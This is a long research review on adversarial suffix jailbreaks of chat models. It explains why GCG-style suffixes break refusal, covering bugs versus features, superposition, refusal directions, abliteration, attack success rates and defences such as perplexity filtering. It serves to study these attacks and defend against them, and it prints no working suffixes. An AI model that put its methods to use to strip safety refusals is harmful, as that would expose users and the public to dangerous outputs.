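Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call an altered image an "adversarial bug" if it exploits a blind spot in one particular set of weights. To find these bugs, they trained four more copies of a classifier with the same procedure but different random seeds. An altered image that fools the original but barely changes the copies' predictions is probably a bug. They scored the effect on the copies from 0, for no change, to about 1, for a change as large as that between two ordinary pictures from the two classes.

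The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the attack could change each pixel value by at most 3 steps out of 255, 39.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.1. With a limit of 8 steps, 0.2% did. Bugs therefore need smaller changes to the image, but when larger changes are allowed, the search mostly finds images that also fool the copies.

Bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues made images designed to fool the original classifier but not the copies, then slightly cropped, rotated, flipped or recoloured them. The original classifier labelled 85.7% of the altered images correctly. Ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time after the same changes.

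Some results on suffixes resemble this pattern. Suffixes optimised on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model usually fail on the 13-billion one, and swapping the two halves of one such suffix stopped it from working even on the 7-billion one. But the larger model is not a retrained copy of the smaller one, so a suffix's failure on it is weaker evidence of a bug than failure on a retrained copy would be.

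If an accidental flaw affects the template tokens, where the model's refusal signal is strong just before it answers, a single suffix could exploit that flaw on many requests. A suffix's universality is therefore not evidence against its exploiting an accidental flaw.

### Patterns that people do not notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples are a natural result of training for accuracy. A classifier learns any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person would notice it. A tiny change to the image can reverse some of these patterns.

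They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker is allowed to make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

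A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small change to the input can reverse its correlation with the label, so a classifier that relies on it is easy to fool. Suppose cats have the label +1 and dogs −1. A faint texture scores 0.1 on average in cat pictures and −0.1 in dog pictures, while ear shape scores 1 and −1. If an invisible change can shift either score by 0.2, an attacker can lower the texture's average in cat pictures from 0.1 to −0.1, but can lower the ear-shape average only from 1 to 0.8.

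To test whether adversarial changes contain such clues, the team built a training set in which nearly every label looked wrong to a person. For example, they might slightly alter a picture of a dog so that a trained classifier labelled it "cat", then store it under that label. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6%. In a stricter test, every picture from a class got the same wrong label, so all dogs were labelled "cat". Relying on visible shapes would then have led to wrong answers, but the classifier still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet version, so the tiny changes must have contained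 information about real cats.

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with images that fooled only the original classifier. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed relabelling, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% in their own runs with ordinary adversarial images. So the adversarial images that transfer to other networks are also the ones that teach a new network something useful.

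This supports Ilyas and colleagues' explanation that attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. They also found that network designs which learned more from the mislabelled pictures were easier to fool with attacks made on the original network. They accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

### Do suffixes carry features?

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, applied this idea to suffixes. (This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who separated harmfulness from refusal.) They collected harmless questions and answers, rewrote the answers either as poems or as point-by-point lists, and optimised one suffix to produce each format. They then added these suffixes to new harmless questions and to harmful requests from AdvBench. These are the results for suffixes made of real tokens, in per cent:

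| Suffix optimised for | Llama-2: harmless answers in that format | Llama-2: attack success | Mistral: harmless answers in that format | Mistral: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 87.2 | 0.0 | 74.2 | 66.8 |
| Lists | 86.8 | 67.8 | 88.6 | 88.3 |

Human raters judged the format, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the attacks. When GPT-4 Turbo also judged the format, its ratings mostly matched theirs, but it counted only 38.4% of Mistral's answers as lists, while the human raters counted 88.6%.

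A suffix optimised only for a harmless format can break refusal. But carrying a feature is not enough. On Llama-2, the poem suffix changed the format as reliably as the list suffix but never broke refusal. The format may also not be the whole cause. Every example answer complied with the question, so the list suffix could have encoded a general tendency to answer as well as the layout.

Zhao and colleagues compared the model's final activation for a request followed by a suffix to its final activations for the request alone and the suffix alone. They used versions of the suffixes made of freely adjusted vectors instead of tokens. With the poem suffix on Llama-2, the combined activation correlated strongly with that of the harmful request alone (0.95). With the list suffix, it correlated more with that of the suffix alone (0.78). The list suffix result fits the finding that successful suffixes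 dominate the information that reaches the template tokens.

The team also looked for features in suffixes optimised to break refusal, by adding them to harmless questions and reading the answers. One suffix made the model write about basic programming, and another made it repeat phrases. Both were vectors, though the team reports similar examples made of tokens. Some suffixes had no visible effect on style, and the team says these might contain no feature, or one the researchers failed to recognise. The hypothesis is hard to refute if features can go unrecognised. The search used example answers as targets, whereas GCG uses a single opening sentence, so some of the style may have come from those examples.

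The readable fragments that Zou and colleagues saw in some GCG suffixes also fit the feature account. If meaningful text works on more requests and models than text that exploits one model's quirks, such fragments should be more common when the search uses more requests and models. Zou and colleagues had the impression that they were, but didn't measure it.

Unreadable strings can also carry useful information. AutoPrompt's string for judging film reviews did, although it included the relevant word "dialogue". Zhao and colleagues contrast their view with that of Cherepanova and Zou (2024), who attribute the weakness to how models process inputs unlike their training text. Both views can hold if an unfamiliar string activates features the model already has, but in an unusual combination.

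### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition gives a reason why such combinations could be harmful. Suppose the model that refuses baking questions has features for baking, poetry and arithmetic, but only two dimensions in which to store them. Three directions in a plane can't all be at right angles. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart:

- baking: (1, 0)
- poetry: (−0.5, 0.87)
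- arithmetic: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each of these vectors scores −0.5 along either of the others. Activating one feature by 1 therefore lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. In general, if feature $i$ has direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ and strength $a_i$, the reading of feature $j$ is

$$\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{h} = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}\mathbf{v}_i)$$

The sum on the right is the interference. It has these effects on a baking question with a strength of 2:

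| Features added to the question | Activation | Baking reading | Poetry reading | Arithmetic reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Poetry 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Poetry 1, arithmetic 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Poetry 2, arithmetic 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the model treats negative readings as zero, it reads the plain question correctly. Superposition is useful because most inputs activate only a few features, so the interference stays small. In the last row, all three features are strongly active, but they cancel out and the model detects none of them. If refusal depends on the baking reading, the model no longer refuses, although the question hasn't changed. With three dimensions, the features could be at right angles and the baking reading would stay at 2.

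A real attack could lower the refusal score by activating many features slightly. If a hundred features each lower the score by 0.05 per unit of activation, activating all of them by 0.2 lowers it by 1. Such an attack might look like gibberish, because the features don't need to have anything in common except their overlap with refusal.

### Toy models and image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the crowding explanation on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the training data led the networks to store more of them in superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. However, the networks became temporarily harder to attack when features settled into pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions,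 so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

They also trained the small networks on adversarial examples, which reduced superposition. On average, features interfered about twice as much in the ordinary networks as in the networks trained to resist attacks.

For a real image classifier, ResNet18, the evidence is indirect because Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition or measure it exactly. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations down into a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant classifiers more accurately, which suggests less superposition. In the last group of layers, images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, but a weaker attack hardly increased the number.

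Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested transfer more directly in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), the published version of a 2025 paper. Each input to their small networks contained evidence for several classes, and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. They could therefore check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

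The attacks closely matched the direction calculated from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

They then varied which features appeared together in the training data and tested 45 pairs of networks in each condition. When features appeared independently, networks with different random seeds arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When features appeared in fixed pairs, 33% transferred. When the data followed a pattern linking all the classes, nearly every network learned the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

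In the toy example, turning all three arrows by the same angle leaves every overlap at −0.5, so adding poetry and arithmetic still hides baking. But if another model stores poetry at 60 degrees to baking, their overlap is +0.5, and adding poetry strengthens the baking signal. On this account, transfer depends on how similarly the two models' features overlap.

In image classifiers, an attack that changed the label from truck to car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted from the overlaps between those classes. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when ten classes were represented in two dimensions and 0.16 when they were represented in ten. The two-dimensional classifier labeled only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, so the strongest result comes from a weak classifier. But a similar pattern appeared without a built-in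 bottleneck. When a stronger penalty on large weights led the network to use fewer dimensions, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Neither they nor Gorton and Lewis tested suffixes on language models. The measurements of suffix push are consistent with either a suffix that lowers the refusal score by activating many overlapping features or one that carries a single feature strongly opposed to refusal.

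### Clean neurons can still write overlapping features

A language model's neurons are the hidden units of the small network that follows attention in each layer. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which researchers took as a sign of superposition. Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons mix unrelated things less than researchers thought.

In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers, including Cammarata himself, had misread the best-known examples of superposition in an image network. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job. A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that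 most neurons in another Qwen model had a single dominant role, but some had mixed roles. Lewis, who co-wrote the superposition paper, also co-wrote the companion paper.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts: text about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and text about the John of the Bible's fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

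These findings concern mixed neurons, but the superposition account of attacks requires only that features overlap. In the toy example, baking, poetry and arithmetic could each have their own neuron, and their contributions would still interfere because all three neurons would write to the same two-dimensional residual stream.

Real models are similarly short of dimensions. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged, and found that the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. A residual stream with several thousand dimensions can't give that many neurons orthogonal directions, though many of them may write related things. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this kind of compression in the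 residual stream but not in the neurons.

The neuron findings weaken one part of the case for superposition. Cammarata trained versions of an image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, instead of combining unrelated ones. If language models also handle limited capacity this way, unrelated features may interfere with each other less than they do in toy networks built to produce such interference.

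The toy example's arithmetic of directions may also be too simple for a language model. There, a stronger push along a direction only increases the same effect. But Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied.

### An experiment to tell the accounts apart

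The feature and superposition accounts are compatible, because a network can learn useful features and store them so that they overlap. Gorton and Lewis interpret the mislabelled-picture experiment this way, suggesting that the altered images activate combinations of useful features that interfere with each other. The accounts differ on why a feature is easy to exploit. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weakness to the data, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. Accidental flaws are compatible with both accounts, and Crawford and colleagues think attacks probably fall on a continuous spectrum from those that exploit bugs to those that use features.

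An experiment could use several small chat models that differ only in their random seeds. The base models might come from a project cited by Crawford and colleagues, which includes fifty pretraining runs of language models, but they would still need identical safety training. Researchers would optimise suffixes on one model and try them on the others. Suffixes that worked only on the original model would probably be exploiting accidental flaws.

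Researchers could then examine the suffixes that transferred. If a suffix relies on a real feature, such as a list format, ordinary text with that feature should also weaken refusal. If it relies on superposition, it should activate many features that each have little effect alone. Their overlaps with the refusal direction should then predict the total drop in the refusal score.

Another test would be to train wider models on the same data. Features can overlap less when there are more dimensions, so attacks that depend on superposition should weaken. Attacks that use a real feature should work about equally well at either width. Wider models may also learn to refuse more reliably, so the comparison would need models that refuse plain harmful requests equally often.

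## What can an attack show about how a model represents things?

A successful attack can show that an internal quantity, such as the refusal score, is part of how that attack breaks refusal. Showing that the same quantity governs refusal without an attack requires further experiments. This distinction matters in the current dispute over whether refusal depends on one direction or several. Researchers have found many directions that change refusal, but in several open models one well-chosen direction is enough to control most of it.

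### Why suffixes make good probes

To find out what makes a model refuse, a researcher needs pairs of inputs that are as similar as possible, where the model refuses one and answers the other. Two requests on different topics make a poor pair, because they differ in topic as well as in whether the model refuses them. An adversarial suffix changes the model's answer without changing the request or the activations at the request's tokens, so the cause of the new answer must lie in the suffix or in the tokens after it.

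GCG can also generate thousands of suffixes. Most of them fail on most requests, so researchers can compare suffixes that work with similar ones that don't. Arditi and colleagues used random strings as controls to measure the effect of adding any text at all. A role-play prompt, by contrast, has no obvious random counterpart, and it also changes the apparent purpose of the request.

The main alternative to an attack is to edit the model's activations directly. An edit is more precise, but it can put the model into a state that no text would produce. An adversarial suffix is text, so any activations it causes are ones the model can reach from text input.

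### The argument, premise by premise

The usual argument runs as follows:

1. The model refuses a request alone or with a random string, but answers it with the suffix.
2. The suffix changes some internal quantity, and random strings do not.
3. If a researcher reverses that change while the suffix stays in place, the model refuses again.
4. Therefore the change in the quantity is part of how the suffix works.

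Without the reversal there is only a correlation, since the refusal score might fall because the model is already about to comply.

Adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse even a question about yoga, so a refusal after the reversal doesn't by itself show how the suffix worked. Suppose a suffix lowers the rye bread question's refusal score only from 6 to 5, and gets an answer mainly through some other effect on the model. Raising the score to 12 would still produce a refusal. A fair test adds back only the amount the suffix removed, and checks that the model still answers harmless questions after the same addition.

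*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a looser version of this test on Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft. GCG suffixes made for the model worked 54% of the time, and suffixes from other models worked 26% of the time. Holding two refusal-related features at fixed values made the attacks much less successful. The paper suggests that suffixes work by suppressing such features. But the values were fixed for every input, whether or not a suffix had lowered them, so the experiment doesn't show that the suffixes suppressed those two features.

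### From the attack to ordinary operation

Even a sound version of the argument applies only to the attack. There are several objections to the further conclusion that the model also uses the quantity to decide about ordinary requests.

Suffixes are strange text and may cause activations unlike any that ordinary requests cause. In the earlier example of superposition, adding poetry and arithmetic to a question hid the fact that it was about baking. This does not show that the model normally uses the presence or absence of poetry to identify baking questions.

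An attack search also needs to find only one way around refusal. If refusal depends on two signals and a suffix suppresses one of them, studying the suffix reveals nothing about the other. Some signals may become active only after an intervention. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of refusal features that stay dormant until something suppresses earlier ones.

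Finally, if a researcher rewards GCG for lowering some quantity, it will tend to return strings that lower it, whether or not that quantity affects the model's behavior. The researcher learns more from whether those strings also break refusal more often. Suffixes found without such a reward are better evidence. In the study of suffix push, the search did not reward a lower refusal score, yet the suffixes that lowered it most tended to work best.

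The strongest evidence for the further step comes from experiments that use no adversarial suffix, such as removing the refusal direction while a model processes harmful requests.

### The case for several directions

Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction by subtracting averages. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead used gradient descent to search for a direction that makes the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed, while its removal leaves answers to harmless requests almost unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing this direction broke refusal about as well as removing the averaged one. It also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, the benchmark that had suffered in the earlier work, by 40% less on average. The averaged direction evidently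 carries some content that has little to do with refusal.

The team then searched for whole regions in which every direction has these properties. They described each region as a cone, built from $N$ vectors $\mathbf{b}_i$ at right angles to one another:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i \;:\; \lambda_i \geq 0 \Big\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ can't be negative, because a negative weight could turn a push towards refusal into a push away from it. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the dimension rose. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller models did.

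A cone alone doesn't prove several mechanisms exist. Suppose the model that refuses baking questions has a single refusal direction, (0.71, 0.71), and refuses whenever the score along it is above 4. The rye bread question is at (4.2, 4.2) and scores about 6. Setting either coordinate to zero halves the score, so the model answers. Adding 6 to either coordinate of a harmless question at (0, 0) raises its score to about 4.3, so the model refuses. Both coordinates pass the tests for a refusal direction, and they are at right angles, yet refusal depends only on their sum. This explanation becomes less plausible in higher dimensions, because removing one of five equal coordinates would leave 80% of the score.

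Wollschläger and colleagues also doubted that perpendicular directions are necessarily independent. When they removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction not change how closely the activations align with the other at any layer. They still found several directions that were independent of the averaged one and of each other, though those found later were less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once broke refusal more often, and removing four or more was more effective than removing the averaged direction.

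These independent directions are better evidence than the cones. In the toy model, averaging would recover (0.71, 0.71), and a direction that did not change this score could not affect refusal. Since such directions do affect refusal in real models, either averaging misses part of a single direction or there is more than one. This evidence is limited because the team trained all the directions on the same target answers, which they had generated using the averaged direction.

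One experiment used adversarial suffixes to test whether input text could suppress one of the new refusal directions, or whether the direction mattered only under artificial edits to the model. The loss for GCG, the suffix search, included an added term that rewarded suppressing the direction. The resulting suffixes suppressed it strongly, so text can affect it. They broke refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. The 36% is harder to interpret because the search also kept its usual target of an affirmative response, which can break refusal by itself.

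### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. They may lack a capability, such as seeing a picture, or the request may be incomplete. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. In Gemma, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to those for missing capabilities or incomplete requests.

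When the team added the directions to the activations, however, all 11 had much the same effect. Each made the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, in similar proportions. The replies differed in style, with one direction leading to replies about the model not being human and another to short expressions of confusion.

If the directions overlap, they should have similar effects. When a direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to a shared refusal direction, a push of 10 along it moves the score along the shared direction by 5, so a strong enough push along any of these directions produces a refusal. Most of the reported refusal rates are also close to 100% for both harmful and harmless requests, and a test can't reveal small differences when the model refuses almost everything.

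Removing directions separated them more clearly. The table shows the percentage of previously refused requests that the models stopped refusing:

| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the 11 | 0–14 | 14–39 | 1–74 |
| One direction computed from a mixture of all 11 | 81 | 70 | 87 |

The low figures in the top row are hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that removing a safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe requests. The bottom row supports both sides of the dispute. No single category's direction works for every category, but removing the mixed direction, which is still a single direction, stops most refusals. A mixture probably works better because averaging over categories cancels what is specific to each.

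The researchers found a similar pattern when they used sparse autoencoders to break the activations into features. A few features were active in many kinds of refusal, while a larger number were active in only one or a few kinds. The researchers present their interventions as evidence that these directions are relevant to refusal, but they don't claim to have proved that the directions mediate it.

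### Harmfulness as against refusal

Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless instructions, so refusal alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

The team therefore relied on the follow-up question about harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". When they added the refusal direction to a harmless request, the answer stayed "No", but this result is ambiguous because "No" also expresses refusal. When a reader raised this online, Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may just bring out words that express refusal, without representing a decision to decline.

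The result is clearer for harmful instructions. The model initially answered "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed its answer to "No". A direction that represented harm would have left the answer as "Certainly".

The test is evidence for two distinct signals, but not necessarily for two mechanisms of refusal. The harmfulness signal could be one of the inputs to refusal, which would explain why adding it also makes models refuse. Zhao and colleagues report that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely affected the harmfulness signal, so a model can keep the signal and still stop refusing. Chua and colleagues found that some readable jailbreaks suppress one signal and some the other, which would be hard to explain if the two were the same.

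A harmfulness score may also measure something other than harmfulness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed harmfulness directions at the last token of the instruction, as Zhao and colleagues had done. In 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of that token explained the scores. A direction found this way may therefore largely reflect how the example sentences end. Some signal remained after a correction for the last token. The objection weakens any conclusion that rests only on reading the scores, but it doesn't apply to experiments in which adding the direction changes the model's answer.

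Translating a harmful request can also stop a model from refusing it, even when the model's activations still distinguish it from a harmless one. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) tested three open models on 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. On average, Llama-3.1-8B complied with about 8% of the requests in languages with abundant training data, such as English and French, and with over 70% in languages with less. In Yoruba it complied with all of them. For languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Turkish and Swahili, a simple classifier could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's activations, but the refusal score often stayed too low to trigger a refusal. However, a classifier can use information that the model does not use. Each harmless request was a copy of a harmful one with the harmful phrases replaced, so the classifier may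 have recognised particular words.

### Why one direction may still be enough

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) gives the most direct reply to the case for several directions. Abliteration is an informal name for editing a model's weights to remove its refusal direction. The paper accepts that models may represent refusal in several dimensions, but argues that removing one can be enough. As evidence, it cites Joad and colleagues' steering results, along with work on Llama-3-8B in which one dominant direction governed refusal and smaller ones, such as a direction for role play, adjusted it. Removing each extra direction also takes away some of the model's capacity. But the paper also cites a study in which removing several directions worked better than removing one.

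A model may represent refusal along several directions even if one direction is enough to control whether it refuses. Much of the evidence for several directions is about how the model represents refusal, so it doesn't rule out control through a single direction.

In some models, though, tests have not found a single direction that controls refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested three directions in OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. Removing the one measured at the end of the prompt stopped 4% of refusals, and removing the one measured at the end of the chain of thought stopped none. Removing the third, an average over the chain of thought, stopped 88%, but only by making the output incoherent. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no single direction, layer or attention head that carried refusal in the Qwen models it studied, although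 refusal in SmolLM2-1.7B came close to depending on just one direction. The paper did not test individual neurons or sparse features, so a small number of those could still carry refusal.

The number of refusal directions may depend on how developers train a model to refuse. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training with more varied refusal openings can spread the refusal signal over more dimensions and make removing one direction less effective. If so, older chat models, which nearly always open a refusal with the same few words, would be the most likely to have one dominant direction.

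Nearly all of this work looks for linear directions. *INSEP* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved and notes that no known attack on a model's weights estimates the refusal mechanism non-linearly. If the mechanism is curved or conditional, one method could find several directions and another a single imperfect one.

### Attacks aimed at the refusal signal

Researchers have also tested these ideas by changing the search to reward suffixes that lower the refusal score. This should produce better suffixes if the score helps to cause refusal, but should only make the search less effective if the score is a by-product.

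In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) made one GCG suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests. On Llama-2, the suffixes worked on their own requests 34% of the time, but the best suffix worked on 88% of all the requests. On Llama-3, the figures were 2% and 18%. Choosing the best of 50 inflates the second figure in each case, but even a randomly chosen suffix did better on the whole set than suffixes did on the requests they were made for. The researchers suspected that strong suffixes turn off a general refusal mechanism rather than merely forcing the model to produce a particular sentence. They also found that luck in the search and the choice of starting request explained part of the pattern.

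IRIS, an attack designed to test the idea, adds a penalty on the refusal score to the usual loss. This raised the success rate on Llama-3 from 2% to 50%. The rate reached 58% when the researchers also replaced the standard "Sure" sentence with an answer the model had given while its refusal direction was removed, so most of the gain came with the penalty. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers chose among versions of the method using the same 50 requests on which they measured success.

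A gain this large is good evidence that text can break Llama-3's refusals by lowering the refusal score. It doesn't show that ordinary GCG suffixes work this way, because IRIS searched specifically for suffixes that lower that score. In the suffix push study, however, a similar reward barely raised success on the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The two experiments used different models, judges and penalties, any of which might explain the difference.

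The IRIS suffixes made on Llama-3 also transferred to other models. They worked on 82% of requests to Vicuna and 90% to Mistral, while plain GCG worked on 12% for Vicuna and at most 44% for Mistral. On GPT-4o, IRIS raised the rate from 2% to 22%. The search never used these models' own refusal directions, so the result suggests that they share some of Llama-3's refusal mechanism. But the suffixes worked on only 8% of requests to Llama-2, even though it belongs to the same family as Llama-3. The paper reports higher rates on closed models for a version that starts from a hand-written jailbreak, so those rates are less informative about suffixes.

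Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, went further and dropped the target sentence altogether. Their activation-guided GCG searches only for a suffix that brings the refusal score close to zero. They varied where the search measured the score, treating each choice as a hypothesis about where refusal is located. These are the results on Llama-2-7B-Chat, in per cent, under three judges:

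| Condition | No refusal phrase | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary GCG | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Score lowered at one layer and one token | 84 | 6 | 4 |
| Score lowered at one token, all layers | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Score lowered at one layer, all tokens | 81 | 3 | 1 |
| Score lowered at all layers and tokens | 91 | 9 | 1 |
| Refusal direction removed directly | 98 | 54 | 62 |

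Cakar and colleagues conclude from the 91% that refusal is distributed through the model, though they concede that a broader objective might just give the search more useful gradients. The table supports their conclusion only weakly. Targeting all layers or all tokens worked slightly worse than targeting one point, and only targeting both helped. The single-point version also scores higher than the full version on HarmBench's classifier. Each suffix row reports results for only one string, so chance could explain gaps of this size. The search used the refusal direction from one layer throughout, and no suffix can change the activations at the request's tokens, so the "all layers and tokens" objective is narrower than its name suggests.

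The gap between the judges is more informative. The suffixes removed refusal phrases from most replies but almost never produced harmful answers, whereas removing the direction from the activations often did both. Lowering the refusal score with text can evidently stop a model from using refusal phrases without making it comply. This fits Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that the refusal direction partly controls the wording of refusals, although the replies may also have been off topic. The phrase count is unreliable, as the 39% figure with no suffix shows.

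Cakar and colleagues also report that larger models resisted attack within the study's computing budget. This test used a different method, a continuous search for an affirmative answer, which did not involve the refusal direction. Success by the phrase count fell from 58% on the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 34% on the 4-billion version and zero on the 12-billion version. Cakar and colleagues suggest that larger models may spread refusal over more dimensions. But the results show only that this search failed on the largest model at that budget, which is not evidence about how the model represents refusal.

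### A check that needs no suffix

If the link between refusal and the refusal score appeared only with gibberish suffixes, it might be a product of unusual activations. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) looked for it in ordinary text in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They compared questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, with open-ended versions of the same questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B refused some of the open-ended questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones. In the baking example, the model would decline to say which flour suits rye bread but would pick the right letter from four options.

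Most of the effect came from the instruction to reply with a single letter. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, this instruction cut the probability of the word that typically opens a refusal from about 50% to 5%. Saying only that the question was multiple-choice left that probability at 34% to 52%.

The refusal signal also fell. For the same questions, the cosine similarity between Llama's activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended form and less than 0.04 in the multiple-choice form. Harmless questions scored about 0.03. Qwen showed a similar but much weaker pattern. So the signal falls along with refusal in readable text too, which partly answers the objection about unusual activations. However, cosine similarity can also fall because activations change in other directions, and the experiment didn't distinguish this from a change along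 the refusal direction.

Epifantsev and colleagues tested for a causal link by disabling the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from 77% to about 65%, and the probability of the refusal word rose from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. In Qwen, refusal didn't return. The researchers interpret the Llama result as direct evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing.

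Letter answers and refusals may compete only at the output. The disabled heads are mostly in layers 24 to 31, well after layer 11, where the team measured the refusal signal, so disabling them can't have restored the signal there. Probabilities also sum to one, so making the letters less likely makes other words more likely, including the first word of a refusal. Disabling random heads doesn't control for this, because it left the letters as likely as before. A stricter test would keep the instruction to answer with a letter, raise the refusal score at layer 11 to its level on open-ended prompts, and check whether the model refuses.

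## Have defences built on this understanding worked?

On small open models, several defences have cut the success rate of GCG suffixes to a few per cent. Most reduce the model's usefulness only slightly, though some make it refuse more harmless requests. Each defence also tests an explanation of why the suffixes work. For example, if suffixes work by weakening the refusal signal, a model that has learned to refuse without that signal should resist them. Such models are more resistant, but so are models trained without any reference to the signal, so a defence's success doesn't prove the theory behind it. Anthropic has also built separate classifiers to guard its commercial models, and in over 1,700 hours of testing nobody found a general way past the latest version.

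### Filtering out gibberish

The earliest defences took advantage of how strange suffixes look. A language model can measure strangeness as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it was choosing between at each step. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\Big)$$

If a model gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the perplexity is about 4. If it gives each of four random tokens a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity is 10,000.

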